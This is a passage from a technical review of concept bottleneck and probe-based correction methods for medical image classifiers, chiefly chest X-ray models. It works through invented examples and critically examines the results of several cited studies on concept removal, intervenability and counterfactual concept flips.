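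Bénard and colleagues also describe a method that needs no replacement value. For each prediction, they find a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the predicted class still scores highest even when every other concept takes its least favorable value. On average, this set contained about half of a head's concepts. The guarantee is stricter than a removal test because those least favorable values might never occur together in a real image.

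### What the model uses and what the task needs

A trained model can depend heavily on a concept that the task doesn't require. In the Waterbirds test, the linear head's accuracy averaged 67.8% over the four combinations of bird and background before any removal. Zeroing the background concepts lowered this to 50.0%, no better than guessing. Bénard and colleagues then retrained the head on the remaining concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak", and it reached 71.6%, better than the original head. Zeroing alone would have made the concepts describing the birds seem almost worthless.

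Backward elimination measures which concepts a task needs by retraining the classifier after each removal. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 20,411 records of skin conditions. Each record marks 48 concepts as present or absent. These labels came from clinicians or from a language model that extracted them from text written by experts. The classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, used only these labels, not images, to choose among nine groups of diseases.

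At each step, the researchers left out each remaining concept in turn and trained a version without it, using 100 resampled training and validation sets. They discarded the concept whose absence gave the best median score, and continued until none were left. They then used a statistical test to compare each smaller set of concepts with the full 48. They could discard 18 concepts without a significant loss of AUROC, but only 8 without a significant loss of average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Average precision is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, and 74% of these records belonged to a single group, inflammatory conditions.

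These 18 concepts may still be useful. Wermelinger and colleagues point out that other concepts can compensate for a missing one, and that the choice of which to discard may be an artifact of the procedure. In the invented pneumonia case, the procedure could discard either consolidation or opacity, and the other would then become indispensable. The count is also approximate, because a loss that isn't significant may still be real and because the researchers tested the smaller sets on the same scores they had used to select them.

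A classifier with only the 16 shape concepts reached an AUROC of 0.711, and one with only the 10 color concepts reached 0.690, compared with 0.829 for all 48. The concepts were therefore only partly redundant, because different kinds added information that the others lacked.

The study used labels instead of predictions from images, so it measures what the diagnosis requires once the findings have been identified. A model that works from images may detect one of two redundant concepts much more reliably than the other. Removing the easier concept would then reduce the model's accuracy, even though either concept appears sufficient when labels are used.

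### Removing a misleading concept for good

Retraining can also bring back the problem that removal was meant to solve. If the training data still link a diagnosis to a confounder, the model can learn the same shortcut through other concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* presents CBDebug, a method meant to break that link in the data before retraining.

1. **Remove.** A person looks through the concepts and marks those that the model shouldn't use, such as "beach" or "forest" for identifying birds.
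2. **Label.** The program records how strongly each training image scores on the marked concepts. These scores serve as labels for the confounder, so nobody has to annotate the images.
3. **Reweight.** The program makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that they no longer go with the marked concepts. It trains a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a given pair of concept scores and class label comes from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is then u = η / (1 − η).
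4. **Augment.** Images with low weights, which fit the misleading pattern, are the most likely to receive an added patch or overlay of a marked concept. For example, the program might blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water. The class label stays the same.
5. **Retrain.** The model trains again on the altered images, using the weights.

An invented set of 100 chest X-rays illustrates the effect of the weights. Half of the patients have a pneumothorax, and most of these patients already have a chest drain. A user has marked "chest drain" as a concept to avoid.

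| Group | X-rays | Share of the data | Share after shuffling | Weight of each X-ray | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 25 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 25 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 25 |

In the first row, an ideal classifier gives η = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45) = 0.36, so u = 0.56. All four groups now have the same total weight, and the drain no longer predicts the diagnosis. But the ten unusual patients count for as much as the other ninety, which can make training unstable. The augmentation step is meant to reduce this problem.

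Six people tried the method on two kinds of concept model. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each a recurring image patch, while the post-hoc concept model used about 10 to 30 concepts described in words. The table gives each model's accuracy on the combination of class and surroundings where it did worst.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | Post-hoc model, MetaShift |
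|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little but harmed the post-hoc model, perhaps because the post-hoc model had so few other concepts to use. Ordinary retraining brought back the reliance on the background. In one example, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" in the model's main evidence for landbirds.

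CBDebug gave the best result in all four columns, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. For the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16 points, and reweighting without augmentation did slightly better, at 55.6%. Removing concepts can also lower average accuracy. When a language model chose which concepts to remove from a classifier of celebrity faces, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%.

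The only medical test used skin lesions, and a language model again chose the concepts. The original model's AUROC was 0.393, worse than chance, which suggests that a confounder was misleading it. Removal alone gave 0.417, ordinary retraining 0.377 and CBDebug 0.580. Even the best of these is far too low for clinical use. The method also treats a marked concept as misleading for every class, so a radiologist couldn't remove chest drains as evidence for pneumothorax while keeping them as evidence for another diagnosis.

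## Correcting concepts inside an ordinary chest X-ray classifier

An ordinary chest X-ray classifier has no concept scores for a doctor to correct, but its hidden layers may still hold information about findings such as pleural effusion. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to correct concepts by changing a hidden layer directly. After some extra training, the paper's black-box classifiers gained more from correction than concept bottleneck models did. But the diagnosis in these experiments followed almost entirely from the concepts, which may explain much of the gain.

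### Reading and changing a hidden layer

The method splits a trained network at one of its hidden layers. The part before the split turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, z, and the part after it, g, turns z into a diagnosis. Correction takes three steps.

1. Train a small classifier q, called a probe, to predict the concepts from z. This step needs images with concept labels but leaves the network as it was.
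2. When a doctor supplies corrected concept values c′, find a new list z′ that is close to z but makes the probe output values close to c′.
3. Run g on z′ to get the new diagnosis.

The second step minimizes

λ × concept loss( q(z′), c′ ) + d(z, z′),

where the concept loss measures how far the probe's output is from the corrected values, and d is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The number λ, which is unrelated to the λ of joint training, sets how much the corrected values matter compared with staying close to the original layer.

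In this invented example, a linear probe gives effusion a score of 0.2, and the doctor corrects it to 1. The probe computes its score from w · z plus a constant, where the weight vector w has length 5. Moving z at right angles to w would add distance without changing the score, so the best edit moves z along w. It stops when another small step would add as much distance as it takes off the concept loss, weighted by λ. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that happens at a score of 1 − 1/(5λ). If the current score is already above this, z doesn't move.

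| λ | Effusion score after the edit | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Laguna and colleagues tried these five values of λ on animal photographs and found that larger values made correction more effective. Larger values also push the layer further from what the network produces by itself. On synthetic data, many edited layers fell outside the range of the original ones at λ = 0.4. For the X-rays, the researchers used λ = 0.8 without tuning it.

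Whether the edit changes the diagnosis depends on g. If g is roughly linear near z, with weight vector u, then moving z a distance t along w changes the diagnosis logit by

t (u · w) / ‖w‖.

This is zero when u and w are at right angles, so a probe could detect effusion perfectly from a layer even though correcting effusion there would not change the diagnosis.

### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues turn "intervenability", Koh and colleagues' informal term, into a number, the expected fall in prediction loss:

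intervenability = average of [ loss( g(z), y ) − loss( g(z′), y ) ],

where y is the true diagnosis and the average runs over patients and over the choice of concepts to correct. In the earlier worked example of a missed pneumonia, correcting "clear lung fields" raised the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.32 to 0.66. With the negative logarithm as the loss, this is a fall from 1.14 to 0.42, so the patient adds 0.72 to the average. A patient whose prediction gets worse adds a negative amount.

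Low intervenability isn't always a fault, because a network that already detects every finding has nothing to gain from being given the correct values. The definition also assumes that the user wants the true label. In *Concept Layers* (2025), a proof of concept on restaurant and shop reviews, the researchers reduced the influence of the concept "Economy" for an imagined user who didn't care about prices. The model then changed some reviews from negative, the correct label, to positive. The user might welcome this change, but it would lower the model's intervenability.

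Because the formula is differentiable, training can raise intervenability directly. Maximizing it alone would be risky, since a network could score higher just by making its uncorrected predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues instead minimize

(1 − β) × loss( g(z), y ) + β × loss( g(z′), y ).

The experiments use β = 1, which leaves only the loss after correction. Each training step corrects a random half of the concepts to their true values. Training changes only g, while the probe and the layers before the split stay fixed. In the notation above, this training can turn u toward w.

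### Results on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Like Chauhan and colleagues, Laguna and colleagues used "No Finding" as the target and the other 13 labels as concepts. They kept only each patient's latest radiograph and dropped those with uncertain labels, which left 54,276 images from MIMIC-CXR and 49,408 from CheXpert. For the black box, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from scratch with four additional layers on top. They edited the output of the second additional layer.

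The comparison included a jointly trained concept bottleneck model, a post-hoc concept model and two other ways of fine-tuning the black box. One added the concept values to the hidden layer as extra inputs, and the other trained the network to predict the concepts as well as the target. The table gives AUROC before any correction. For the black boxes, the concept columns show how well a linear probe predicted the concepts.

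| Model (AUROC) | MIMIC-CXR: concepts | MIMIC-CXR: target | CheXpert: concepts | CheXpert: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.744 | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.786 |
| Post-hoc concept model | 0.707 | 0.801 | 0.597 | 0.819 |
| Black box, concepts as extra inputs | – | 0.773 | – | 0.749 |
| Black box, also trained to predict concepts | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.684 | 0.768 |
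| Black box, fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.744 | 0.808 | 0.668 | 0.819 |

Fine-tuning for intervenability improved the black box even before correction, but the post-hoc concept model did almost as well. Both methods trained the later part of the network, g, on validation images that the black box had not seen in training. This alone might account for the improvement. The researchers could have checked by fine-tuning g on the same images without editing any concepts, but they report no such test.

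They then corrected increasingly large random sets of concepts on the test images, repeating the experiment with ten random initializations. The paper shows the results only as curves. In both datasets, correction did not help the original black boxes, but it clearly helped the networks fine-tuned for intervenability, which overtook the concept bottleneck models. Correcting concepts in the post-hoc concept models had no effect or made them worse. On MIMIC-CXR, concept bottleneck models had similar curves whether they were trained independently, sequentially or jointly, unlike in the knee experiments of Koh and colleagues.

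Fine-tuning also improved calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The fine-tuned networks had better calibration curves than the original black boxes or the concept bottleneck models. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.444 to 0.314 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.305 to 0.201 on CheXpert. Post-hoc concept models scored about as well (0.301 and 0.207), so the benefit isn't specific to training on edited layers.

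The MIMIC-CXR scores are oddly high, given that lower is better. Under the usual definition, a model that gave every patient a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, which beats all six models. Either the models' probabilities were still poor after fine-tuning or the researchers calculated the score differently.

### A target that follows from the concepts

The true concepts nearly determine the target, as in the CheXpert test by Chauhan and colleagues. The labeling software marks a report "No Finding" when it detects no finding other than support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, so 12 of the 13 concepts determine the label.

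Confirming a single effusion is enough to call an X-ray abnormal, whatever the other concepts are. If a patient has three of the 12 findings, correcting four of the 13 concepts at random would include at least one of those three 71% of the time. A rule that called an X-ray abnormal whenever a corrected concept was present would therefore perform better as more concepts were corrected, without using the image. Laguna and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

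The fine-tuned networks may have beaten the concept bottleneck models because fine-tuning trained g on a mixture of true and predicted concept values, which is what it receives in the test. g could easily have learned to treat one confirmed finding as decisive. The head of a concept bottleneck model trains on either predicted scores or true values, but not on a mixture. A fairer comparison would also fine-tune that head on randomly corrected concepts.

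Errors in the labels can also make the results look better than they are. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) compared the software's labels with a radiologist's reading of 687 reports. For "No Finding", the software had a precision of 0.382 and a recall of 0.867. The precision was low partly because the sample contained only 30 truly normal reports. If the same error rates held across the whole collection, where a third of the reports carry the label, about 87% of the "No Finding" labels would be right.

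When the software overlooks an effusion, it can get both the concept and the target wrong. "Correcting" the effusion concept to absent then moves the network toward the wrong answer, but this registers as an improvement in the test because the stored target contains the same mistake.

### What the probe reads and what the network uses

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information correlated with a concept, but the network may not use that information to produce its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as one of the two main difficulties with probes.

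Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the problem with a skin-cancer classifier. They trained it on images that never showed a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to rely on one. They then examined its hidden layers using test images in which a lens often appeared with melanoma. But as the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe's score for the lens rose to 12% of the total importance it gave to all the concepts and classes.

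The researchers' own method, ICON, estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. By this estimate, the lens explained less than 1% of the variation in each of the last two layers. Chest findings such as edema and effusion often occur together, so a probe for edema could similarly be detecting effusion in part.

The original black boxes of Laguna and colleagues may encode concept information that they don't use for their predictions. Probes on these networks reached AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.665, well above chance, but supplying the correct concept values didn't improve the predictions. The probes may also have been too inaccurate. Marcinkevičs (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Explore, Support, and Interact* includes these experiments, warns that edits through a poor probe are likely to be spurious and may harm predictions.

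Intervenability depends on the probe and the editing method as well as the network. On animal photographs, correction was much more effective with a nonlinear probe than with a linear one, the kind used for the X-rays. Measuring the distance between z and z′ by their angle made correction less effective on those photographs, and correction then slightly lowered the original black box's AUROC.

Fine-tuning doesn't reveal how the original network reached its diagnoses, because it changes the part that computes them. If the original g didn't use the direction that the probe associates with effusion, fine-tuning can make it depend on that direction. A doctor can correct the fine-tuned classifier, but its response to a correction is no evidence about why the original classifier made its mistakes.

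### How many concept labels it takes

The method needs fewer labels because only the probe and the fine-tuning use them. In the MIMIC-CXR experiment, the validation set held 10% of the images, or about 5,400 radiographs with 13 labels each, while the concept bottleneck model trained on about 43,000 labeled radiographs. Marcinkevičs gives the validation share as 20%, which would be about 10,800 radiographs.

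Laguna and colleagues found useful effects on synthetic data with 30 concepts after probing and fine-tuning with only 50 labeled examples. X-rays would probably need many more because some findings are rare. In the counts by Johnson and colleagues, 0.9% of studies are positive for "pleural other", a label for less common abnormalities of the lung lining. A random set of 50 studies would contain fewer than one positive example on average, and a set of 5,400 would contain about 49.

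Software extracted the labels from reports with little effort, but labeling 5,400 images by hand would be a large task for a hospital's radiologists. Laguna and colleagues also tried labels from a vision-language model on everyday photographs, and fine-tuning again made correction more effective. In that experiment, correcting a concept meant setting it to the vision-language model's label, which could itself be wrong. They did not try such labels on chest X-rays.

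### When the diagnosis can bypass the concepts

With a linear probe for 13 concepts, the edit changes z only along combinations of the probe's 13 weight vectors, so everything else in the layer reaches g unchanged. If that includes signs of the hospital or scanner, the network can still use them after a doctor has corrected every concept. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, a full set of corrected scores fully determines the diagnosis.

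The extra information can also improve predictions. In one synthetic test, the target depended on 120 concepts, but the researchers supplied only 30. The black boxes outperformed the concept bottleneck model, and still did after fine-tuning made them more responsive to correction. Real diagnoses often depend on signs missing from a concept list, though the "No Finding" target is an exception.

*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector computed partly from the image. Letting image information bypass the concept scores raises accuracy on data similar to the training set but makes correction less effective, especially on data unlike it. Ordinary concept bottleneck models still respond well to correction on such unfamiliar data. Laguna and colleagues trained and tested within one hospital's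 images at a time, so they did not examine data unlike the training set, where a compulsory concept layer might help most.

A doctor also has to notice that a concept is wrong before correcting it. On CheXpert, the concept bottleneck model's concept scores had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.668 for a probe of the fine-tuned black box. The bottleneck model would give the doctor a better list of concepts to start from, even though correcting them improved its target predictions less than the black box's. Developers who want a compulsory concept layer can also add one to an existing network, as *Beyond Explanation* (2026) does for ultrasound images and chest X-rays.

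### Changing the network for later images

Editing a hidden layer corrects one prediction at a time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticize this limitation in *Intervening in Black Box*. They also object that the method leaves the network's parameters unchanged, although fine-tuning for intervenability does change the later layers. Their alternative, CBM-HNMU, uses a temporary concept model to find concepts that cause errors, then retrains the black box.

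1. Find classes that the black box often confuses with one another in the validation images.
2. Build a linear concept model that imitates the black box on those classes. GPT-3.5 writes the concepts, and CLIP compares them with image patterns extracted from the black box's hidden layer.
3. For each confused class, set to zero the weights of the concepts that most often count against the right answer or in favor of a wrong one.
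4. Train the black box to reproduce the edited concept model's predictions for the confused classes and its own earlier predictions for all other classes.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on photographs of flowers, birds, aircraft and everyday objects. The largest gain was 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10. For six combinations of network and dataset, they also repeated the procedure after removing concepts at random.

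| Accuracy (%) | Original black box | Random concepts removed | Harmful concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28 | 94.72 | 95.36 |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41 | 62.51 | 62.67 |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63 | 64.75 | 64.94 |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24 | 97.81 | 98.20 |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75 | 75.23 | 75.39 |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88 | 69.97 | 70.94 |

Removing harmful concepts raised accuracy by 0.72 points on average, and removing random ones raised it by 0.30. About 40% of the gain therefore didn't depend on identifying the right concepts. Some of it may come from imitating the concept model. The researchers could have checked this by skipping the removal step. They also chose how many concepts to remove by taking the best result from several experiments, which could make the gains look larger than they would be on new images.

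Xiong and colleagues did not test their procedure on medical images. On chest X-rays, removing a concept for a whole class could do harm even if it raised average accuracy. For example, other pneumonias cause consolidation more often than COVID-19 does, so the procedure might stop a classifier from counting consolidation toward COVID-19, even though some patients with late-stage COVID-19 have it.

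## Finding the smallest concept change that flips a prediction

*Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) starts from single misclassified images, whereas Xiong and colleagues removed harmful concepts for whole classes and then retrained a black box. The program searches for a small change to the concept scores that corrects the diagnosis, called a "flip", and then trains the label head on the changed scores. A flip doesn't have to match what the X-ray shows, unlike a correction by known labels.

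### A concept layer on a frozen network

The method starts with an ordinary chest X-ray network, whose weights stay fixed. Thapa and colleagues fit a linear map so that Ah + b, where h is the network's feature vector for an image, approximates BioMedCLIP's vector for the same image. BioMedCLIP is a vision-language model trained on fifteen million scientific image-text pairs. The ten concept scores are the similarities between the mapped vector and ten phrases drawn from radiology reports, and the label head is linear.

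Like Yan and colleagues' model, this one is close to a linear classifier on the image features h, so it can't use anything in the image that a linear layer applied directly to h couldn't use.

### The search, line by line

1. Take an image that the model misclassifies, together with its true class.
2. For each concept, compute the gradient of the true class's logit, meaning how fast the logit changes as the concept score changes. Rank the concepts by the absolute size of this gradient.
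3. Take the top k concepts, starting with k = 1.
4. Try all 2ᵏ ways of setting these concepts to 0 or 1, leaving the other scores as they were, and run the label head each time.
5. Stop at the first assignment that gives the true class. If none does, increase k by one and return to step 3, up to a maximum depth K.

With a linear head, the gradient in step 2 is the concept's weight for the true class, so the ranking is the same for every image of that class, whatever its concept scores.

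In this invented case, the patient has edema and the model diagnoses a pleural effusion. The other classes have much lower logits. The patient has no pacemaker, and the costophrenic angles are sharp, so the model's mistake is its score of 0.9 for "blunted costophrenic angles".

| Concept | Score | Weight for edema | Weight for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinct lung vessels | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
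| Pacemaker | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Blunted costophrenic angles | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| **Logit** | | **2.80** | **3.45** |

The concepts already stand in order of their weight for edema, so the search starts with the lung vessels and then adds the pacemaker.

| k | Indistinct lung vessels | Pacemaker | Logit for edema | Logit for effusion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
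| 1 | 0 | 0.1 (unchanged) | 1.20 | 3.05 | Effusion |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 (unchanged) | 3.20 | 3.55 | Effusion |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 3.00 | Effusion |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 3.50 | Effusion |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.05 | 3.50 | Effusion |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.55 | 4.00 | Edema |

The sixth assignment flips the diagnosis. In the worst case, a search to depth K tries

2 + 4 + … + 2ᴷ = 2ᴷ⁺¹ − 2

assignments, which is 14 for K = 3, 62 for K = 5 and 2,046 for all ten concepts.

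The search doesn't always find the smallest change. Here, setting the pacemaker to 1 would have been enough by itself, but the search had fixed the lung vessels at 0 or 1 before it reached the pacemaker. Setting the blunted angles to 0 would also have been enough, and would have corrected the actual mistake. The search stopped before reaching the angles because they have the smallest weight for edema. They matter because of their weight for effusion, which the ranking doesn't use.

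A better ranking would use the most that each concept can add to the margin between the two classes:

(weight for edema − weight for effusion) × (new score − old score),

with the new score set to 0 or 1, whichever helps more. This gives 2.25 for the angles, 0.90 for the pacemaker, 0.30 for the vessels and 0.20 for the heart. With only two classes, taking concepts in this order always finds a flip with the fewest changes. With more classes, a program could simply try everything. Each of ten concepts can stay unchanged, become 0 or become 1, which makes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible changes, a light load for a head this small.

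### How a flip becomes a training example

Thapa and colleagues pair each altered list of scores with the image's true class and fine-tune the label head on these pairs. The head already classifies every added example correctly, because the search stops once the prediction is correct. Training still changes the weights because the usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises toward 1.

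For a linear head with two classes, one training step adds

η (1 − p) c′

to the true class's weights and subtracts the same amount from the other class's weights. Here c′ is the altered list of scores, p is the probability the head gives the true class, and η is the learning rate. In the edema case, p is 0.63. With η = 0.1, the step raises the edema weight for "pacemaker" by 0.037. It also raises the edema weight for "blunted costophrenic angles" by 0.033, because the wrong score of 0.9 is still in the list. The head has now learned two false lessons from one patient.

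The step still improves the prediction for the original image. With the image's unaltered scores, edema was 0.65 below effusion before the step and 0.50 below after it. A few more steps would correct the diagnosis. Fine-tuning on flips can therefore raise accuracy even when the flips are medically wrong.

One training step on the unaltered scores, with the same true label, would have narrowed the gap further, to 0.41. Ordinary training on misclassified images is therefore the natural comparison for this method. The search helps only if training on the altered scores works better than training on the original scores of the same images.

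### Results on five chest diseases

The chest X-ray test used the CheXpert 5x200 benchmark, which *MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes as 200 images for each of five diseases, with each image positive for only one disease. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (one linear layer trained on the frozen network's features) | 53.7% | 0.821 |
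| Concept model before fine-tuning | 57% | 0.82 |
| Concept model after fine-tuning on flips | 59% | 0.84 |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy here, and the concept model was more accurate than the probe even before fine-tuning. A linear layer on the same features could make nearly the same decisions, so the difference probably comes from how the weights were fitted. With five classes and ten concepts, the concept model has only 50 weights, while a probe on 1,000 features would have 5,000 and could overfit more easily. The two AUROCs were practically equal, so the concept model was no better at ranking patients.

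The 59% is not high for this benchmark. Wang and colleagues reported 59.4% without fine-tuning on the benchmark's classes and 59.6% with it, although their model had already trained on other labeled CheXpert images. Research teams draw their own 5x200 samples, so the comparison is approximate.

The improvement was also uneven. AUROC for edema fell from 0.83 to 0.80, so a hospital that mainly wanted to detect edema would have been better off without the fine-tuning. If the overall figures are simple averages over the five diseases, the overall rise of 0.02 means that the other four gained about 0.03 on average.

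Thapa and colleagues also tried the method on ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic. Across the two datasets, they report that fine-tuning maintained performance and occasionally improved it.

### Could the gain be chance?

Both versions of the model classified the same 1,000 images, so the evidence for the 2-point gain depends on how many wrong predictions fine-tuning corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 57% on 1,000 images is about 3 points either way. This is larger than the gain, but it is too pessimistic a test because it ignores that the images were the same.

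*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the probability that the model with the higher measured accuracy is really no better than the other. The formula uses the number of test images, the two accuracies and the share of images that both models classify correctly. For a gain from 57% to 59% on 1,000 images, it gives the following.

| Right both before and after | Repaired | Spoiled | Probability of no real improvement |
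|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 40 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 520 | 70 | 50 | 3% |
| 470 | 120 | 100 | 9% |
| 370 | 220 | 200 | 16% |

Fine-tuning a small head probably leaves most diagnoses unchanged, which would put the result near the top of the table, so the gain could be real. But the accuracies are rounded to whole percentages, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, and at 1 point the evidence would be much weaker. The drop for edema is no more certain, because with 200 edema images and 800 others, an AUROC of 0.83 has a margin of error of almost 0.04.

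The test also probably did not use all 1,000 images. The paper gives no split into training and test images for CheXpert. It reports one average that counts each disease equally and another that weights each disease by its number of images. These averages would be identical if each disease had 200 test images, but they differ, so the tested groups were probably unequal in size. If the test set held 200 images, a 2-point gain would mean four more images classified correctly. Ten corrected predictions and six new errors would produce that gain, and the formula would then put the probability of no real improvement at 17%.

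Small gains like this are common in the field. Christodoulou and colleagues examined 43 classification papers from a leading 2023 medical imaging conference and estimated that in 86% of them, the method reported as best had more than a 5% chance of not being the best. They calculated that confirming a 1-point gain in accuracy typically takes at least 4,000 test images.

These calculations don't help if the flips came from the test images. Thapa and colleagues took the flips from "held-out data", which could mean a separate validation set or the test set itself. Each flip includes the image's true label and every concept score that the search didn't change. If the head trained on flips from the test images, it had already seen the correct labels for some of the images it was tested on, and 59% would overstate its accuracy on new patients. A head with 50 weights can't memorize many images,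 but memorizing only about 20 would account for the whole gain.

### What a flip can say about causes

Thapa and colleagues present their interventions as a way to separate causal concepts from spuriously correlated ones. In the invented case, the flip depended on a pacemaker that the patient didn't have. Pacemakers don't cause edema, but both are common in people with heart failure, so a model could easily learn the association. The flip shows that the model counts a pacemaker toward edema, but it doesn't show whether the model should.

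*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains networks so that each concept has a measurable effect on the output. It limits its claims to effects inside the model, as Koh and colleagues did. The pacemaker is causal in that sense, although it has no causal role in the patient's edema. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) similarly distinguishes changing the prediction that someone is infected from changing whether they are infected.

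A large effect on the prediction doesn't show that a concept defines the class either. Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a concept model on simple drawings in which shape defined the class but color usually went with it. Changing the color had an effect of 0.17 on the prediction, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for changing one of the three shapes, so ranking the concepts by effect would have put color, the confounder, first.

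The concept change that corrects a mistaken prediction can be spurious. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) trained 20 animal classifiers, each with one planted confounder. For example, one classifier's training images showed dogs only in snow. They then took misclassified images without the confounder and searched for concept changes that would correct the prediction, such as adding snow to an image of a dog on grass. The planted confounder was among the top three concepts for 95% of the images, compared with 4% for a classifier trained without it.

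This makes flips useful for finding shortcuts, which is how Abid and colleagues used them, but risky as training data. For example, training a model on concept scores that mark snow as present, with the label "dog", would strengthen the association that caused the error.

Training with flips can have the opposite effect under different conditions. When Dominici and colleagues trained their concept model together with a network that generates flips, the effect of color fell to 0.02 and the effects of the shapes rose. They had true concept labels for every training image and rewarded flips that stayed close to the original concepts. Thapa and colleagues had no such labels for individual images, which they name as a limitation.

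Comparing concept changes with medical knowledge is only a partial check. Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, searched for concept changes that would make a model predict one of three diseases for X-rays labelled "No Finding". For an enlarged heart, the top five concepts almost always included the main sign on a list from radiologists. For pleural effusion, they included about half of the main signs. But because the X-rays were labelled "No Finding", the patients presumably didn't have even the signs that matched the list. A match shows that the model associates the right signs with a disease, but not that the altered concept scores describe the patient accurately.

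Abid and colleagues restrict their search so that it can't add a concept the image already seems to contain, remove one that seems absent, or raise a concept above the highest level in the training data. These limits rule out some pointless changes, but the search can still make a false one, such as adding a pacemaker that isn't in the image.

A radiologist could check the new concept scores against the X-ray. If the scores are correct, the flip is an ordinary correction and a sound training example. If they are wrong, the concept should be listed as a suspected shortcut, and removing it and retraining would be better than training the head on it again.

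## Concepts chosen by radiologists and read from reports

Thapa and colleagues had no concept labels for individual X-rays, so they could not check whether a flip was correct for the patient. A team from the University of Edinburgh and NHS Lothian built three concept bottleneck models, ClinicXAI, XpertXAI and XpertCausal, using labels taken from radiology reports. For each model, a radiologist chose the concepts and a program searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR for phrases that express them.

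### From 28 phrases to six concepts

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, aimed to distinguish X-rays with suspected lung cancer from healthy ones. A radiologist highlighted phrases in 100 reports that would matter in a visual diagnosis. This gave 28 concepts, 24 for cancer and 4 for healthy lungs. A program then marked each concept as present or absent for 2,374 X-rays, half of them healthy, ignoring negated mentions in the reports.

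The model predicted these concepts poorly. Its highest-scoring concept matched the report for only 27.3% of X-rays. This was partly because the list had six wordings for a nodule, including "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities", and an image contains little information about which wording a radiologist will choose.

The radiologist then grouped the phrases into six concepts: mass, nodule, irregular hilum (where vessels and airways enter the lung), irregular lung tissue, irregular mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and unremarkable. The highest-scoring concept now matched the report for 97.1% of X-rays. The best label head was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. Its F1 for cancer rose from 0.757 with 28 concepts to 0.942 with six. A black-box classifier built on the same type of image network, InceptionV3, scored 0.780.

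The 97.1% seems to cover all 2,374 X-rays, including those used in training, so it may overstate performance on new patients. The lead over the black box is also surprisingly large. One output of the concept predictor scored "unremarkable", which is almost the same as "healthy", so it had nearly the same task as the black box and used the same kind of network and the same images. The more detailed labels may have helped, but a well-trained black box should have come closer to the concept model's result.

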